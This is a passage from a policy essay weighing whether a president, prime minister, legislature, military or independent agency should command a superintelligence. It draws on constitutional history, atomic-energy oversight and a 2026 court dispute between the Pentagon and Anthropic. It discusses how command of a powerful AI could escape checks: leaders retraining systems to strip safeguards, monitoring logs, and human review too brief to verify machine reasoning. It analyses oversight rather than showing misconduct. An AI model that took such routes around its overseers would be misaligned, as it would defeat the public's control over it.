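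DiNapoli presents his model as an alternative to Rozenshtein's proxy, but a president who commanded a superintelligence would probably have both. The same system could recommend an order and carry it out within hours. The president would then no longer need the advisers who might argue against the order or the officials who might refuse to carry it out.

### The checks that obedient officials would remove

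In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter identify four checks that depend on human officials and that a government would lose if obedient AI agents replaced its staff.

Human officials can refuse an order. American law protects them from punishment if they refuse an illegal order, and a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they obey one. They also have consciences and political views. An AI agent has none of these reasons to resist unless someone builds them in, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government systems for obedience.

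Officials also leak. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and the surveillance Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 because insiders spoke up. Engineers would design government AI to keep secrets, so a leader with something to hide would have a good reason to assign the work to AI instead of officials.

When a policy takes thousands of officials several weeks to carry out, its victims have time to ask a judge to stop it. If AI agents carry it out overnight, the victims can only sue afterwards, and compensation from the federal government is hard to obtain and may not repair the damage.

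The last check is attribution. Investigators can usually establish that a person works for the government, but an AI agent acting online need not reveal whose it is. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of someone hacking a rival politician. This undermines Hamilton's best argument, because voters can't make use of having a single person to blame if they don't know that their government was responsible. Good records would strengthen it, because a president with a perfectly obedient machine and a complete log of his orders could not claim that a subordinate had misunderstood him.

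O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to keep AI out of government. They grant that it could make the executive branch more efficient and more responsive to the elected president, that speed and coordination have many uses, and that the human bureaucracy is not especially efficient. Some of them favour an expansive role for AI. Rozenshtein's lecture lists further benefits, including faster services, better compliance with the law and less bias. These benefits are large. The officials who delay an unlawful order also delay lawful ones, and a voter who chose a president for his policies can fairly complain if the civil service quietly blocks them.

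Some of the four checks could also remain. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government AI to report abuses to Congress or to comply automatically with court orders. These designs would restore some of what human officials provide, but they would depend on standing instructions. A president who also controlled the system's training could have those instructions removed.

### Fixed terms and confidence votes

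A prime minister might seem a safer commander than a president, because parliament can remove a prime minister at any time. The political scientist Juan Linz made a broader case for parliamentary government in an essay he first wrote in 1985. Mainwaring and Shugart (1997) summarise his reasons in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*. A president and a legislature can both claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which is right. A fixed term makes it hard to replace a president who has lost everyone's confidence. A popular mandate can give presidents an inflated sense of mission, even if they won only a modest share of the vote. Direct election also makes it easier for political outsiders to win.

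These traits would all be worrying in the commander of a superintelligence. A president in a dispute with the legislature would control the system while the dispute lasted, and an outsider would owe little to a party that might restrain him.

Mainwaring and Shugart accept much of this but deny that presidents are more likely to take all the power. They write that a prime minister whose party has a majority and votes together is "virtually unconstrained between elections". The governing party's legislators could bring the government down, but they rarely want to, because their own seats depend on its success. A president's opponents, by contrast, may control the legislature for years.

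Parliamentary democracies have a better historical record than presidential ones. Of the 33 countries that Mainwaring and Shugart count as continuously democratic from 1972 to 1994, 22 were parliamentary and only six presidential. But many of the parliamentary countries were rich or had been British colonies, and Mainwaring and Shugart think part of the difference reflects where each system was adopted. Linz (1990) called the United States "quite exceptional", so his warnings about presidential government may apply least to the presidency most likely to acquire a superintelligence. All of these countries relied on human officials, and nobody knows how either system would fare without them.

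### The same order from a president and a prime minister

Suppose that at nine in the evening a chief executive hears that foreign spies are moving money through the country's banks. He orders the superintelligence to break into every bank's computers, copy the customers' records and freeze any suspicious accounts. He does not ask a court for warrants, and the superintelligence finishes by midnight. The order is probably unlawful, although a willing government lawyer could make a case for it.

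| Who might stop it | If an American president gave the order | If a British prime minister gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers and advisers | They could object at once if they knew, but the president could overrule or dismiss them | They could object at once if they knew, and mass resignations could end the prime minister's career within days |
| Courts | A judge could unfreeze the accounts within hours or days of a lawsuit | Much the same, but Parliament could pass a law making the order legal after the event |
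| Legislature | Removal would probably take weeks or months and needs two-thirds of the Senate | The House of Commons could bring down the government within days, by a simple majority |
| Voters | At the next election, up to four years away, if the president can stand again | At the next general election, up to five years away |

Nobody listed in the table could be sure of stopping the order before midnight. Only people in the room would have a chance, and neither leader would need to have anyone there. By morning, customers would notice that their cards no longer worked, and some would go to court. A judge could order the government to release the money, but couldn't make the machine's commander forget what was in the records. If the order had been only to copy the records, the customers might never have found out.

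The two systems differ more in how they remove a leader. The Senate has never convicted an impeached president. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president within hours by declaring him unable to do the job, but that procedure is meant for incapacity, and a healthy president could contest it. A British prime minister can be forced to resign much faster. In July 2022 Boris Johnson announced his resignation two days after senior ministers began to quit. But he remained in office for two months while his party chose a successor, which would be a long time to leave a superintelligence under a leader his party had rejected.

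A confidence vote could therefore prevent a second bad order more easily than the first. It would help only if legislators learned of the first order and disliked it, and a governing party might approve of an order that had caught spies. A hostile American Congress would be more likely to investigate but less able to remove the president. In either system, removal would end the leader's command only if the machine obeyed whoever held the office. A leader who expected to lose a vote might also use the machine to prevent the vote.

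## Command by the legislature

Impeachment and confidence votes come after a leader has given a bad order. If the legislature held command, the leader would need its consent to give the order lawfully. The case for legislative command draws on an old idea about who should make the rules in a free state and a newer one about weapons that let one person kill millions.

### Locke on lawmakers and rulers

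The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the legislature is the supreme power in any state. He reasoned that whoever can give laws to another must be his superior, and the legislature gives laws to everyone, including the executive. The legislature can also take back the power to carry out the laws and punish whoever has used it badly. Its authority comes from the people, who consent to obey laws that their chosen representatives make.

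Locke still required legislators to govern by published, standing laws that were the same for rich and poor. He thought a person was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commanded 100,000 others than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men, because the commander's will is no more likely to be good than anyone else's, but he has 100,000 times the force. A superintelligence could give its commander the labour of far more than 100,000 people, with no risk of desertion. Locke's remedy is easy to adapt, since a standing instruction constrains the machine roughly as a statute constrains an official.

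Under the American constitution, only Congress can declare war, and the government can spend only the money that Congress appropriates. Congress can't fund an army for more than two years at a time, so each newly elected House has a chance to refuse more money. A similar limit on a state superintelligence project would make the commander return to Congress regularly and explain what the machine had been doing.

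Congress's powers to declare war and control the budget are both weaker than they look. Congress last declared war in June 1942, against Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Congress Enacts Last Official Declaration of War*, and presidents have fought many wars since without a declaration. Control of the budget might fail because a superintelligence could earn a great deal by selling its work, and a project with its own income would have less need for congressional funding. To preserve its control, Congress would have to bar the project from keeping its earnings.

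### Scarry's "Thermonuclear Monarchy"

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, has argued against leaving vast destructive power to one person. Her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a few people kill a very large number. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) explains her view that the Constitution put two obstacles in the way of war. Congress had to declare it, and the population had to fight it. Soldiers could refuse, and Scarry thinks the South lost the American Civil War partly because 250,000 of its soldiers deserted. Nuclear weapons removed both obstacles, because a president can launch them within minutes without a vote or an army.

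Scarry (2017) writes in *In the United States, Just 1 Person Has the Power to Kill* that the arrangement is catastrophic "even in the hands of the best of men", so her case does not depend on the president being reckless. Secrecy makes it worse. She counts nine occasions on which presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and says that the public knew about only one of them at the time, the Cuban missile crisis, and learned of the rest 30 or 40 years later.

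An obedient superintelligence would be out of ratio in the same sense. It would also leave no soldiers who could refuse orders, so the legislature's consent would matter even more. But Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with government and that states should dismantle them. Applied to superintelligence, her reasoning supports a ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose at least as well as it supports command by Congress.

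A superintelligence also differs from a bomb in that most of its uses would be harmless or helpful. Scarry's argument can allow for this, since she wants a society to put obstacles in the way of injury and leave good things alone. On that principle, the legislature would have to approve an attack on another country's computers but not the design of a vaccine. Someone would still have to decide which orders need approval, and some biological research could be used either to injure people or to help them.

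*Absolute power*, Business Standard's review of the book, calls the argument highly abstract and objects that Congress gave up most of its power over war long ago. Scarry replies in effect that nuclear weapons "infantilized" Congress, and that Congress would recover its stature if it got the power back. Nobody has tested this, because no nuclear state gives its legislature a vote on launching the weapons. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu tried to give Congress sole authority to start a nuclear war, according to The New York Review of Books.

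### Whether a large body is harder to capture

Someone who wanted to misuse a system that only Congress could command would need the support of a majority of the 435 representatives and a majority of the 100 senators. Bribing or frightening that many people is much harder than corrupting one president, and it is hard to keep secret. Members also come from rival parties and have to defend their votes to their constituents.

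The number of members makes it difficult to seize command through Congress, but party discipline weakens this protection. If members vote as their leaders tell them, a plotter needs to win over only the leaders of the majority. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'", and that its members are more loyal to their parties than to the institution. A superintelligence could also lobby all 535 members at once, with a different argument for each. Having so many members also makes it difficult for Congress to use command well.

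### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to commanding a dangerous technology through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. After a fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control the technology, a 1946 law gave control to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the committee to oversee it. Each chamber supplied nine members, no more than five of them from one party. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, which examines the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, quotes scholars who called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

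Its power came first from access to information. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions before they were made. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department for its nuclear work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about nuclear matters. Other legislators knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

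The committee could also block decisions. From 1951, the commission had to submit any proposal to share restricted data with another country to the committee, then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days. Congress later applied the procedure to other matters, such as long-term electricity contracts. These were legislative vetoes, which let Congress or one of its chambers cancel an executive action without passing a law. The committee often got its way just by threatening a veto.

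For a time, the US Congress shared command of a secret and highly technical programme through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Observers credit the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it. The committee had about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees ten. It sent the same bill to both chambers, and if they disagreed, its own members negotiated the compromise. By 1960 one member, Craig Hosmer, was complaining that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the Atomic Energy Commission.

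The arrangement worked best when the committee was united and the executive didn't resist. In the 1950s the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information, arguing that he was also a confidential adviser to the president. In 1973 a later head of the commission, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganised its staff without the committee's approval, and succeeded because the committee's members disagreed.

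Its members also came to identify with the programme they oversaw. They wanted more nuclear power, urged a cautious commission to expand, and rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects they liked. When Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by Admiral Hyman Rickover's influence over it. The committee supported Rickover's costly nuclear ships and submarines. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Few other members of Congress had the knowledge or the access to correct it. Worries about reactor safety, waste and the spread of weapons eventually turned Congress against the committee. Other committees took over parts of its work, and in 1977 Congress abolished it.

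A committee that oversaw a superintelligence would face the same temptation in a stronger form. Its members would see secret demonstrations of what the machine could do for the country's defence, and perhaps for their own constituents, and would have good reasons to want more of it. Replacing some members every few years would help, although new members would take time to understand the system.

### What *Chadha* took away

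In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ended the kind of veto the committee had relied on. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after his student visa expired, and the House of Representatives had voted to cancel their decision. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill in both chambers and sending it to the president.

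Suppose a president orders a superintelligence to disable a foreign power grid, and most members of Congress object. They can pass a bill to stop him, but he can veto it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators could protect the order. A congressional committee can no longer block such an order by its own vote.

Congress could avoid much of this by reversing the default. A statute could forbid the system from attacking foreign infrastructure unless a later law permitted it, so that the operation would stop if Congress did nothing. The president could veto that statute too, so Congress would do best to pass it before the system existed or attach it to funding the project needed.

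Reviving the joint committee would be harder than copying its statute. In Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004), a senior Republican Senate aide said, "Nobody wants to serve on a joint committee." Each chamber had spent decades taking back authority from such panels. The Congressional Research Service notes that the House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, yet the commission that investigated the 2001 terrorist attacks called intelligence oversight dysfunctional. The joint committee's power depended heavily on its members' personalities and on an executive branch that rarely resisted it.

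### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected them to hold at least 54 seats in the Senate and more than 250 in the House, and predicted that investigations by many committees would cover AI and data centres (*What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027*, 2026). The new majority will be able to demand records and compel testimony, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026). These demands are difficult to enforce in court, and Morrison Foerster says negotiation usually settles disputes over them.

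*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members have promised to investigate, with headings for AI companies, chips, data centres and surveillance. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

Such inquiries could expose a great deal, but mostly about decisions that officials and companies have already made. The atomic energy committee took part in decisions before they were final, and it had sole jurisdiction over the subject. Several committees with subpoena power are harder for an industry to win over than a single friendly one, but they also come less close to exercising command.

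### A three-day debate at machine speed

Legislatures are slow, and a superintelligence would make the delay much more costly. Suppose that one day of the machine's work equals between a month and a year of human thought. During a three-day debate, the machine, or a rival state's machine, could do between three months' and three years' worth of thinking. The same assumption gives these results for real cases:

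| What Congress did | Time it took | Equivalent in human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of war on Japan in 1941, from the president's arrival in the chamber to his signature | About 4 hours | 5 days to 2 months |
| Authorisation of force in 2001, from the White House's draft to the final vote | About 2 days | 2 months to 2 years |
| The same authorisation, from the attacks to the president's signature | 7 days | 7 months to 7 years |
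| The wait before the atomic energy commission could share restricted data abroad | At least 30 days | 2.5 to 30 years |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946, from the bill's introduction to signature | 224 days | About 19 to 224 years |

The declaration of war on Japan shows how fast Congress can act. President Roosevelt reached the Capitol at 12:12 p.m. on 8 December 1941, and the Senate voted at 1 p.m., according to Time's *THE U.S. AT WAR*. The House agreed by 388 votes to one. Roosevelt signed the declaration at 4:10 p.m., the Associated Press reported that day in *WAR DECLARED BY U.S.; 1,500 DEAD IN ATTACK ON HAWAII*. But Japan had bombed Hawaii the day before, and almost no one opposed the declaration.

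The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) describes how Congress negotiated the text in 2001. On 12 September, the day after the attacks, the White House sent over a draft that would have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Party leaders bypassed the committees and negotiated directly with the White House. They limited the authority to force against those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them. On 14 September the Senate passed the result 98 to 0 and the House passed it 420 to 1.

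So Congress removed a very broad grant of power in about two days, but it also made compromises. The House rejected a proposal that could have made the president report on his actions every 60 days. The final text let the president determine who was responsible, and government lawyers later cited the law to justify electronic surveillance without approval from the special court that normally authorises it. A hurried law for a superintelligence could leave similar gaps, and its commander could have the machine search for them.

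The table exaggerates the problem in one respect, because events would not move as fast as the machine thinks. Factories would still take time to build, and ships would still take days to cross an ocean. The machine could also keep working while members debated, and might find them a better option. The delay would do the most harm when a rival's machine could act immediately through computer networks.

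### How a legislature could keep up

Locke thought a legislature need not sit constantly, because laws can be made in a short time and stay in force while someone else carries them out. This suggests that Congress could command a superintelligence through standing instructions alone. It could spend months writing them before a crisis, and the machine would apply them instantly when the crisis came.

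A superintelligence would be hard to command through legislation because it would keep producing options that no legislator had imagined. Congress might forbid attacks on foreign hospitals without saying whether the machine could secretly copy a hospital's records, or install software that would let it switch off the power later. A detailed rule would miss new cases, and a broad one would leave the decision to whoever interpreted it. Locke saw a version of this problem in foreign affairs. He thought that fixed laws were a poor guide there because so much depends on what other countries do, and that a government had to leave these matters largely to the judgement of the people in charge.

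A small committee could deal with cases that the rules didn't cover. Eighteen members might hold a secure call within an hour, and on the same assumption a superintelligence would do between one and 15 days' worth of human thinking in that time. The committee would be fast enough to approve a planned operation but too slow to repel an attack that took minutes. It would also lose much of the protection that a large membership gives, because ten members would be a majority. The atomic energy committee shows how a small group with secret knowledge can drift away from the chamber that appointed it. After *Chadha*, a committee also couldn't issue binding vetoes.

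Legislators could also use AI themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether it could help Congress draft and negotiate bipartisan laws quickly, and write more precise rules for the government's use of AI. A good system could search thousands of possible texts for one that majorities in both chambers would accept. They also ask whether the executive's own AI could send real-time updates to chosen committees, which would automatically keep those committees "fully and currently informed" if they could trust the updates. O'Keefe and colleagues leave these questions open.

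Drafting is only part of the delay. If an AI wrote a compromise in five minutes and members took a day to read and discuss it, the rival machine would still gain a month to a year of thought. Members could avoid that delay by letting AI proxies bargain and vote for them. But if all 535 proxies ran on the same model, whoever trained it could influence every vote, making Congress easier to capture.

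*The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* (Bhagwat and Brownstein, 2025) proposes a slower remedy that relies on people. Expert advisory agencies would prepare bipartisan bills, and Congress would vote on them under a fast-track procedure. The proposal responds to the Supreme Court's expansion of presidential power, but it would also suit standing instructions, which need technical knowledge and regular revision. It would help little with an operation that had to begin that night.

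### Who would give the operational orders

Even Locke, who put the legislature above every other power, didn't want it to run the government. He thought it was too large and slow, and feared that people who both made the laws and carried them out would exempt themselves. He preferred legislators who met, made laws and then went home to live under them, because an assembly that sat permanently might come to see its interests as separate from everyone else's. A legislature that stayed in session to direct a superintelligence would carry the same risk.

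In a parliamentary system, ministers would be the obvious people to give the orders, since they usually sit in parliament and need its support. Command by the legislature would then look very much like command by the prime minister. The American constitution makes it hard for Congress to appoint a commander of its own. Its members can't hold executive office, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive work to an official it can remove.

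Congress would write the rules, and the president, or someone under him, would give the orders within them. Locke thought the executive should be able to act without the law's permission, and sometimes against it, when the public good required it, as in pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. With a superintelligence, a president could claim that almost any threat would become a disaster before Congress could meet. Congress would have a real share of command only if the machine obeyed the statute when the president's orders conflicted with it, and the president couldn't have it retrained to do otherwise.

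## Command by the military

Even if Congress wrote the standing instructions, a president would need people to run the machine and pass on his orders. The armed forces could start sooner than anyone else because they already have staff with security clearances, guarded sites, officers on duty at all hours and a chain of command. Under military law, soldiers can be punished for disobedience but are also expected to refuse plainly illegal orders.

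The army has done something similar before. From 1942 General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb in July 1945. But civilians did much of the technical work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, and some of the laboratory's scientists refused the army's proposal to put them in uniform.

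In the United States, military command would leave the president in charge, because the constitution makes him commander-in-chief. It would mainly put more people between him and the superintelligence. An order to freeze the nation's bank accounts would pass through the defence secretary and several officers, any of whom could object or consult a lawyer. This is safer than having the president instruct the superintelligence directly, but it could carry out his orders without those officers, so a president who wanted to act quickly could bypass them.

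The main objection is that a superintelligence would do far more than fight. It could design medicines, plan the national budget and manage factories, so the officers commanding it would make decisions about civilian life that democracies don't give to soldiers. The state could limit the military to its own copy for defence work, but that copy would be as capable as the others, and only its standing instructions would keep it out of civilian affairs.

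Hardly anyone openly proposes that generals should command a superintelligence. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, comes fairly close in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, which says that nationalisation and "a Manhattan-scale project" may become necessary if the development of artificial general intelligence threatens the constitutional order. But he means direct government oversight, not command by generals, and he wants a national debate about how to use a safe superintelligence under the constitution. Harris and Harris also preferred a civilian department, the Department of Energy, which exists partly because Congress took the atomic bomb away from the army.

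### How the army lost the bomb and got it back

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator, and would have let serving officers hold these posts. It would also have imposed long prison terms for security breaches. May's committee planned only one day of hearings. Manhattan Project scientists, who had put up with military secrecy for years, went to Washington to lobby against the bill. They feared that soldiers would stifle research and neglect peaceful uses such as electricity and medicine. President Truman's advisers thought the bill gave the president too little control, and he dropped his support.

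In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. Two months later, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic secrets, and supporters of military control gained ground. The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces could follow the commission's weapons work and object to its decisions. The final law put the civilian commission in charge but required a military officer to run its weapons division. It also kept much of the army's secrecy and allowed the death penalty for anyone who disclosed atomic secrets in order to harm the United States.

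On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the army's laboratories, factories and bombs. Soldiers still guarded the storage sites, while the commission's civilian staff looked after the nuclear cores, without which the bombs couldn't produce a nuclear explosion. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the weapons to the armed forces. Truman refused, saying he didn't want some lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop one.

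Civilian custody in its original form lasted less than three more years. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let the air force have nine nuclear cores. President Eisenhower transferred far more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. They received the rest of the finished weapons in 1967. The military's main argument was that bombers and missiles were little use as a deterrent if the crews lost time collecting their warheads from a civilian agency. Engineers also began sealing the cores inside the weapons, which left the civilians without a separate part to hold back.

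The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand weapons over to the military, so civilian ownership could lose much of its force without Congress repealing it. Civilians kept other forms of control. A civilian agency still designs and builds American warheads, and from the 1960s electronic locks let civilian leaders withhold permission to use weapons that soldiers already held.

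A civilian body that owned a superintelligence would face the same pressure. In the next crisis, the armed forces would ask for a copy to use without waiting. Truman could transfer nine cores and still decide whether anyone used them, because a warhead does nothing until someone fires it. The military would put a superintelligence to work as soon as it had one, and would give it thousands of orders a day. Handing over a copy would therefore come much closer to handing over command, unless the machine needed a code from outside the armed forces to carry out certain orders.

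### Professional restraint and monitoring

Political scientists have two well-known explanations of why armies that could overthrow civilian governments usually obey them. Samuel Huntington gave one in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that officers are professionals, like doctors, with special expertise and a duty to the society they serve. He thought civilians should let them run military affairs and in return expect them to stay out of politics and obey whichever government holds legitimate authority. Huntington called this "objective control" and contrasted it with tying the army to one class or party, as China ties its army to the Communist Party.

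Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats a military officer as an agent whom civilians have to watch. An officer "works" if he does what they want and "shirks" if he pursues his own preferences, perhaps by exaggerating the cost of an operation he dislikes. He weighs what he would gain by shirking against the likely punishment. Suppose he gains 2 by shirking and loses 10 if he is punished. If civilians have a 30% chance of catching him, his expected loss is 3, so he works. If the chance is 10%, his expected loss is 1, so he shirks. Civilians can raise the chance of catching him with audits, inspectors and a free press. Rivalry between the army, navy and air force also helps, because it gives them reasons to report on one another.

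Huntington's theory relies on the professional restraint of officers, so it works poorly when the force is an obedient machine. That restraint works because thousands of officers share it, and a general with a superintelligence might be able to act without their cooperation. Engineers could train the machine to act like a good officer, but its restraint would last only until someone changed its standing instructions.

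Feaver's theory holds up better. An obedient machine would have no reason to shirk, so civilians could stop worrying about its motives and watch the officers who give it orders. Those officers would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and a log could record every order they gave. Monitoring the machine's work as it happened would be much harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that people who supervise fast military AI trust its output too readily and have too little time to check it, so they end up rubber-stamping it. Civilians would also lose the rivalry between the services as a check on the military if every service relied on the same system. And punishment deters a general only if someone can arrest him, which a general in command of a superintelligence might be able to prevent.

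If the machine's restraint depends on its standing instructions, someone has to set them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over a weaker version of the question of who that should be.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the limits by technical means.

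In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called its concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

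Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

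The government could not immediately stop using Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that the military used Claude in its war with Iran, as part of a system that helps identify targets.

### Two courts, two answers

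The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting the company.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the statute. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

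The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute on 25 September. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised military work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to anything the company had said (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The dissenter, Judge Karen Henderson, had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, and had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

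The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and keep it out of defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would.

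### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, while the courts were considering one company's contract, Trump signed a memorandum that covers all companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

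In effect, the memorandum transfers the power to change a system or shut it down from its maker to the executive branch. The company could still train the model, but would need permission to alter the version that soldiers use. This makes sense for anything as important as a radar network, since an army doesn't want its supplier to be able to switch off its equipment during a war.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. A machine therefore can't be part of the chain, and commanders remain responsible for what it does. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI systems respect the chain of command. But the memorandum says little about unlawful orders from within the chain. It forbids unlawful surveillance and the censorship of free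 speech, but it creates no rights enforceable in court, and a president can replace it as easily as Trump replaced his predecessor's. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

### Who may set the limits

The government's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that could forbid a lawful operation would be putting its private views above the decisions of both. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a practical argument that armed forces can't plan properly when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Gregory Katsas, one of the appeals judges, pointed out in May that a military relying on AI will soon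 need a newer model, which the company has yet to train and could train differently.

Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and says it has never objected to a particular operation. It argues that Claude isn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision, which its engineers are well placed to judge. Its argument about surveillance concerns gaps in the law. An agency can buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into a detailed history of each person's life. Permitting "all lawful uses" would allow any use that Congress hadn't foreseen and so hadn't banned, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding such uses.

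The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little at the time, and the real dispute was over who had the right to set them.

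The government is right that permanent limits on an army should not depend on a company. But the president and his appointees were the ones demanding unrestricted use, so removing the company's limits left more to the executive branch's judgement and did not give Congress a say. Congress could settle the matter by statute. As a modest start, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exempt defences that have to react faster. Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious mistake by today's systems. But a superintelligence that did a month to a year of human thinking per day would do between two and a half minutes' and half an hour's worth in that time, and the person would have little chance of checking its reasoning.

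As a separate company, Anthropic could refuse. Hegseth could drop the company because, as he told Amodei, he had other suppliers. If the military built its own superintelligence, no supplier could refuse it, and any limits would have to come from Congress, the courts or the officers themselves.

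## Command by an independent agency modelled on a central bank

If neither politicians nor generals can safely command a superintelligence, a state could give the job to officials whom no politician can easily dismiss. Democracies already do this with monetary policy. A central bank sets interest rates, which affect mortgages across the country, and in most rich democracies the head of government can't normally tell it what to do. Economists have an explanation for why elected governments gave up this power, and much of it also applies to a superintelligence.

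### Why governments hand over control of money

A government that can create money is tempted to create too much. It can pay its bills without raising taxes, and extra spending before an election makes people feel richer until prices rise. In Zimbabwe, annual inflation rose from 24,411% in 2007 to an estimated 89.7 sextillion percent in November 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010).

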